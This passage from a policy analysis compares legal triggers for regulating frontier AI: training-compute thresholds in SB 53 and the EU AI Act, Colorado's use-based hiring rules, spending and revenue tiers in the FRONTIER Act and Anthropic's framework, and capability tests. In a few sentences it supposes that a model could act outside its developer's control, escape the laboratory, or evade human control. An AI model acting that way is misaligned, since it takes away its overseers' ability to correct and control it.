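The other part of the Act regulates the models themselves. By default, it treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, whatever anyone uses it for. Regulators can also weigh other criteria. Bommasani and colleagues list these as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost, time or energy of training, test results, and reach, such as having 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert regulators to a dangerous model that falls below the numerical thresholds. A model distilled with 2 × 10^24 operations would escape SB 53 and fall below the EU's threshold, but EU regulators could still designate it as posing systemic risk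 because of its abilities or popularity.

An employer in the EU might buy a hiring tool built on one of these large models. The model's developer would have duties because of the model, and the tool's provider and the employer would have duties because the tool is used for hiring.

Mowshowitz had predicted that use-based regulation in America would come to look like the EU's, with an ever-growing list of rules for anyone who deploys AI. The policy writer Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, shared the worry. He cited California's contractors, who already had to document all their uses of generative AI. So far they have been partly right. Colorado and the EU both wrote demanding rules for deployers, but Colorado repealed most of its rules before they applied to anyone, and the EU postponed its own by 16 months.

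### Two models under two kinds of law

A software company might train a small model with 10^21 operations to rank job applicants and sell it to a Denver employer with 40 staff. A frontier laboratory might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, 300,000 times as many, and use it only for its own research.

| Law | Small model that ranks applicants | Large model used only inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
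| SB 53 (compute) | No duties | Incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk, protection for staff who report dangers. If revenue exceeds $500 million, also a published framework and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (use) | Vendor: documentation on intended uses, training data and known limits. Employer: notice to applicants, an explanation within 30 days of a rejection, a way to correct wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable | No duties while it stays in research |
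| EU high-risk list (use) | Duties for vendor and employer from December 2, 2027, if they offer and use the tool in the EU | No duties from the list while it stays in research |

SB 53 doesn't yet require a transparency report on the laboratory's model, because that duty starts when the model is released. Colorado's law doesn't cover the laboratory, because nobody is using the model for a consequential decision and the law's definition of a developer excludes anyone who builds and uses a system solely for research of this kind.

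If the laboratory used the model to rank applicants for a job in Colorado, it would become a deployer and would have to notify those applicants. Colorado's law would still not require it to tell the state whether the model could help make a weapon or escape the laboratory's control.

### Harms that need no high-risk deployment

A large model can contribute to a catastrophe without anyone using it for a purpose listed in a law. A thief could copy its weights, or the model could act outside its developer's control while still in the laboratory. After release, someone could ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen. A decision about a person triggers the duties in Colorado's law, and none of these cases involves such a decision.

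Mowshowitz criticized Newsom's veto on the grounds that people can quickly turn a capable general model to almost any purpose, so a rule against particular purposes controls very little once the model is public. If the weights are public, he argued, the rule controls nothing, because terrorists and hostile states will ignore it and no one can take the copies back. He concluded that the ability to cause a catastrophe is a property of the model, and that only the developer can prevent one.

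Deployers are poorly placed to help even when they want to. A hospital that uses a model to write patient notes can check the notes and stop using the model if the notes are bad. But if the model also gives weapons advice when someone phrases the question cleverly, the hospital is unlikely to discover this and can't retrain the model to fix it.

Advocates reply first that existing law already covers harmful uses, since murder is a crime whatever tool the killer used. But that law relies on deterrence and punishment, which are weak against someone who expects to die in the attack or lives beyond the state's reach. American law also regulates some products before anyone is harmed, for example by limiting the lead in children's products.

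A16z partly accepts this in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which it published after Newsom signed SB 53. The firm still prioritizes punishing harmful uses, but it also suggests that a federal office test whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or evade human control. It argues that AI adds no new risk of cyberattacks overall because AI strengthens defenders as well as attackers, but it doesn't make that argument about biological weapons.

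The roadmap would also require developers of base models to publish basic facts, including release dates, intended uses, supported languages and terms of use. SB 53 requires much the same of frontier developers in its short transparency report. The firm would exempt "less powerful models", which a law can't do without some measure of the model itself. The remaining disagreement with SB 53 is therefore mostly about which measure to use, how heavy the duties should be and whether states or Congress should impose them.

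### What regulators can find out about use

Li later co-led the group that wrote the California Report. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators start from a law's purpose and choose a threshold to match. If the purpose is to limit harm from widespread deployment, for example in hiring or public benefits, they consider a measure of impact a natural fit. They call such thresholds promising but warn that developers may not know where people are using their models, especially open ones. They therefore want the state to build other ways to monitor the market.

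Reports of harm could supply some of this information. Bommasani and colleagues propose a system in which developers must report incidents and users can choose to. They warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as some evidence on the reporting of vaccine reactions suggests.

The problem is worse for thresholds that count users than for those that depend on the type of use. A developer may not know how many people run its open model, but an employer knows whether it uses software to rank applicants. The employer may still dispute whether the ranking affected its decision. Companies judged for themselves whether New York City's law on automated hiring tools applied to them, and widely ignored it. Colorado's phrase "materially influence" leaves room for the same evasion. The attorney general's draft rules would presume such influence in some circumstances, and the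 Chamber of Commerce wants him to narrow that presumption.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, resolves neither complaint in his veto message. It does not cover small models, and a frontier developer's duties are the same whatever its customers do with the model. But those duties are much lighter than SB 1047's, so a compute threshold that sometimes covers a harmless model is easier to defend.

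## The case for triggers based on the developer or the model's abilities

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 and distrusted rules about use, so he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan looked for another option. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies, whatever their individual models are like. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say a legislature could count only spending on computing.

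A company knows its budget before it trains anything, so a trigger based on that budget can work for duties that start before training. But the sample wording counts research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could deny that its project has that aim.

### Why look at the whole company

Some dangers at a frontier laboratory have little to do with any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful training method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. They also imagine a developer that fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages its safety systems. A rule about how companies handle their models would cover neither case.

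Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a developer has a highly capable autonomous model that knows nothing about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a safety assessment, but someone with access to both could combine them. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, even though none took much compute to train.

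Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring against new attacks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution.

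This is a good argument for duties that cover a company's whole conduct, but it is less relevant to the choice of trigger, because a law can use one model's training compute to identify a company and then regulate everything the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and call such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, which Newsom signed nearly three months after their paper came out, is close to this hybrid. A single training run brings a developer under the law, and large developers must then report on security and their internal use of models.

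Supporters of triggers based on the developer or the model's abilities argue that training compute is becoming hard to count. They ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or to repeat a stretch of training that failed. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not the other. A frontier model might also produce a better design for its successor, which might then need too little compute to be covered.

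Duties tied to a model also require someone to decide when a modified model is a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between. Whether a modified model counts as new would then make no legal difference.

They expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The companies may indeed change slowly, but the argument is less convincing about how much they spend, since the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year.

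### Small companies with capable models

In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of developer-level thresholds. They warn that generic measures of a company, such as headcount or revenue, miss small developers with capable models, like the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They expect their trigger to cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they write that they have no very good answer for those models. They argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. They are less worried that companies will split into subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, because banking and labour law already have tests for common control.

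SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a revenue test and a training compute test. The compute test excludes big companies that have no frontier model. But adding a second test can only shrink the group that the law covers, so the combination doesn't solve the DeepSeek problem, in which a small company with a capable model escapes the heavier duties.

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It has to publish a short transparency report and report safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework and faces no fine under SB 53's penalty clause. If better methods let it build the same model with 5 × 10^25 operations, it has none of these duties. Legislators deliberately accepted the first gap, which comes from a revenue test that the California State Assembly's privacy committee added to avoid overburdening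 smaller start-ups. The test was first set at $100 million.

A threshold based on user numbers would catch some companies that a revenue threshold would miss. Ball's own draft statute includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. A company that gives its chatbot away could pass that threshold with hardly any revenue. But the draft counts only people who log in to the developer's system or send it requests, so it leaves out anyone who downloads an open model and runs it elsewhere.

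### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and Congress has not passed it. It starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 and likewise counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To fall in either of the bill's two higher tiers, a developer must also meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Both tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

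| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration and a fee; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
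| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

A large developer's auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, while the licensed organisation that a very large developer must hire judges whether the framework is good enough. That organisation must also tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could then suspend the model. That power covers the models of every frontier developer, including developers in the lowest tier.

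The bill is stricter than SB 53 towards small frontier developers in another way, because its fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to all three tiers. It would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk on AI developers, so the federal trigger would largely replace the triggers in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

A spending test covers a company that has money for training but little to sell. A laboratory might raise $3 billion from investors, spend it over three years and earn $60 million from a few early customers. In California it would stay in the lower tier, because its revenue is far below the threshold of $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would make it a large developer. But if the laboratory had no customers, it would fall into the lowest federal tier however much it spent, because the Act also has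 a revenue test. It is hard to see what that test adds, since a lack of income doesn't make a laboratory any safer if it builds a dangerous model and keeps it in-house.

The federal test also reacts faster. It looks back from the first day of every month, while California's goes by the preceding calendar year.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending figures at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but could not lower them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to target the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the compute needed for an ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations at one review would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. The Under Secretary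 could not lower the threshold even after finding that dangerous models fell below it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 was more flexible and let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but according to the California State Assembly, legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in its Advanced AI Framework. The framework would cover a developer that trained models using more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer with no revenue could therefore still be covered because of its spending.

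Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the text on October 16. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked it the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that established companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

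Sacks would be right if 10^25 operations were the whole test. On the hardware in the earlier examples, such a run costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which many start-ups can afford. But the framework's money tests would exclude nearly all of them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the draft kept the money tests, it would for now apply only to companies with very large AI businesses or research budgets.

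Sacks did say "eventually", and he has a better case about the future. As AI spreads, more software companies will earn $500 million a year from it, and some will train a model past 10^25 operations. Before Sacks's post, Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up earning $500 million a year. The magazine wrote that a handful of promising ones might do so soon.

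The low compute threshold also allows for gains in efficiency. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months, so the lower threshold covers models with that ability for a little over two years before efficient ones start to fall below it.

Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice of tests matters. Their annual figures have stayed the same for three years.

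| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue; spends $2 billion a year on AI; model of 3 × 10^26 operations | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up earning $600 million a year from AI; spends $700 million; model of 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Retailer with $20 billion in revenue, hardly any of it from AI; spends $200 million on AI; model of 1.2 × 10^26 | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
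| Efficient developer earning $40 million; spends $150 million on AI; model of 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Sacks had in mind companies like the start-up in the second row. The California Report warned about developers like the one in the last row, which none of these tests covers, even if its model is as capable as the laboratory's.

Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that outside evaluators would need no licence and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Replying to critics, Cimino defended letting a court decide, promised clearer wording on state laws and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider how much harm a risk must involve. A bill can therefore cover more developers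 than the FRONTIER Act but require less of them, so the compute figure alone is a poor guide to how strict a bill is.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A trigger based on what a model can do would cover the efficient developer in the table. It would also cover distilled models and the small specialised models that Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic accepts in its framework that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

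Test results come late, and Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a further objection about incentives. If finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The public currently depends on these companies for most of what it knows about the dangers. A law could avoid this problem by requiring tests of everyone above some easily checked first threshold, or by having an outside body run them, but the first threshold would again decide who gets tested.

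A legislature would also have to specify the conditions of the test. In the earlier example, a model's success rate rose from 5% to 92% when it made 50 attempts. Whether a model counts as having the ability therefore depends on how many attempts the law allows, and someone with a large computing budget could always give it more.

The federal government is already trying something similar through an executive order of June 2, 2026, which created a classified benchmarking process for frontier models. Five leading developers are helping to write the criteria for which models the process covers, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*, a company blog post summarising a TechTimes investigation. Classified tests are harder to train for, but they also make it difficult for a developer outside the process to know whether it is covered. Officials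 need the developers' expertise to set the criteria, but those developers have an interest in which models are covered.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use abilities once a large developer is already covered. The developer's framework must set out the capability thresholds at which it would consider a model a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them. The developer chooses those thresholds, and a mistake in one doesn't affect whether the law applies.

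*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, instead defines frontier AI relative to the state of the art. Such a definition keeps up with progress without being amended. It would be an awkward legal trigger, though, because a developer's duties would depend on its rivals' latest results, which it can't know when it plans a training run. The law would also stop covering a model as better ones appeared, even though the model's advice on making a pathogen would be as useful as before. Training compute is a worse measure of ability, but a company can at least work out whether it has crossed a compute threshold.

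### Perplexity as a measure of ability

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, the measure behind the loss figures OpenAI had published earlier that month. Perplexity would determine when companies that had already accepted the limits had to stop and show their safeguards. Altman and Brockman did not propose it as a test of which companies a statute covers.

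Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 supports his first point, since the two had about the same loss but very different capability scores.

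The same weaknesses would matter if a legislature used the measure as a trigger. A developer just short of the threshold could stop improving its model's predictions and focus on reinforcement learning, and the model could become far more capable without being covered. SB 53's count of operations at least includes that stage of training. Regulators would also need a common set of secret test text, because OpenAI measured its models on its own code and no other company can reproduce the figures.

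### Writing abilities into a ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies much more heavily on descriptions of ability. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one or more of a list of "precursor" traits. Legislators include precursors because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But the earlier the warning sign, the more likely ordinary systems are to show it already. The magazine Reason made that objection in November, in an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

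A ban needs far more exact wording than SB 53, because a definition that is slightly too broad would make a company's product illegal instead of just adding some paperwork. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Even that ban has to draw a line somewhere between a model that designs its successor alone and a coding assistant that helps an engineer fix the training program, and AI developers use models for nearly everything in between.
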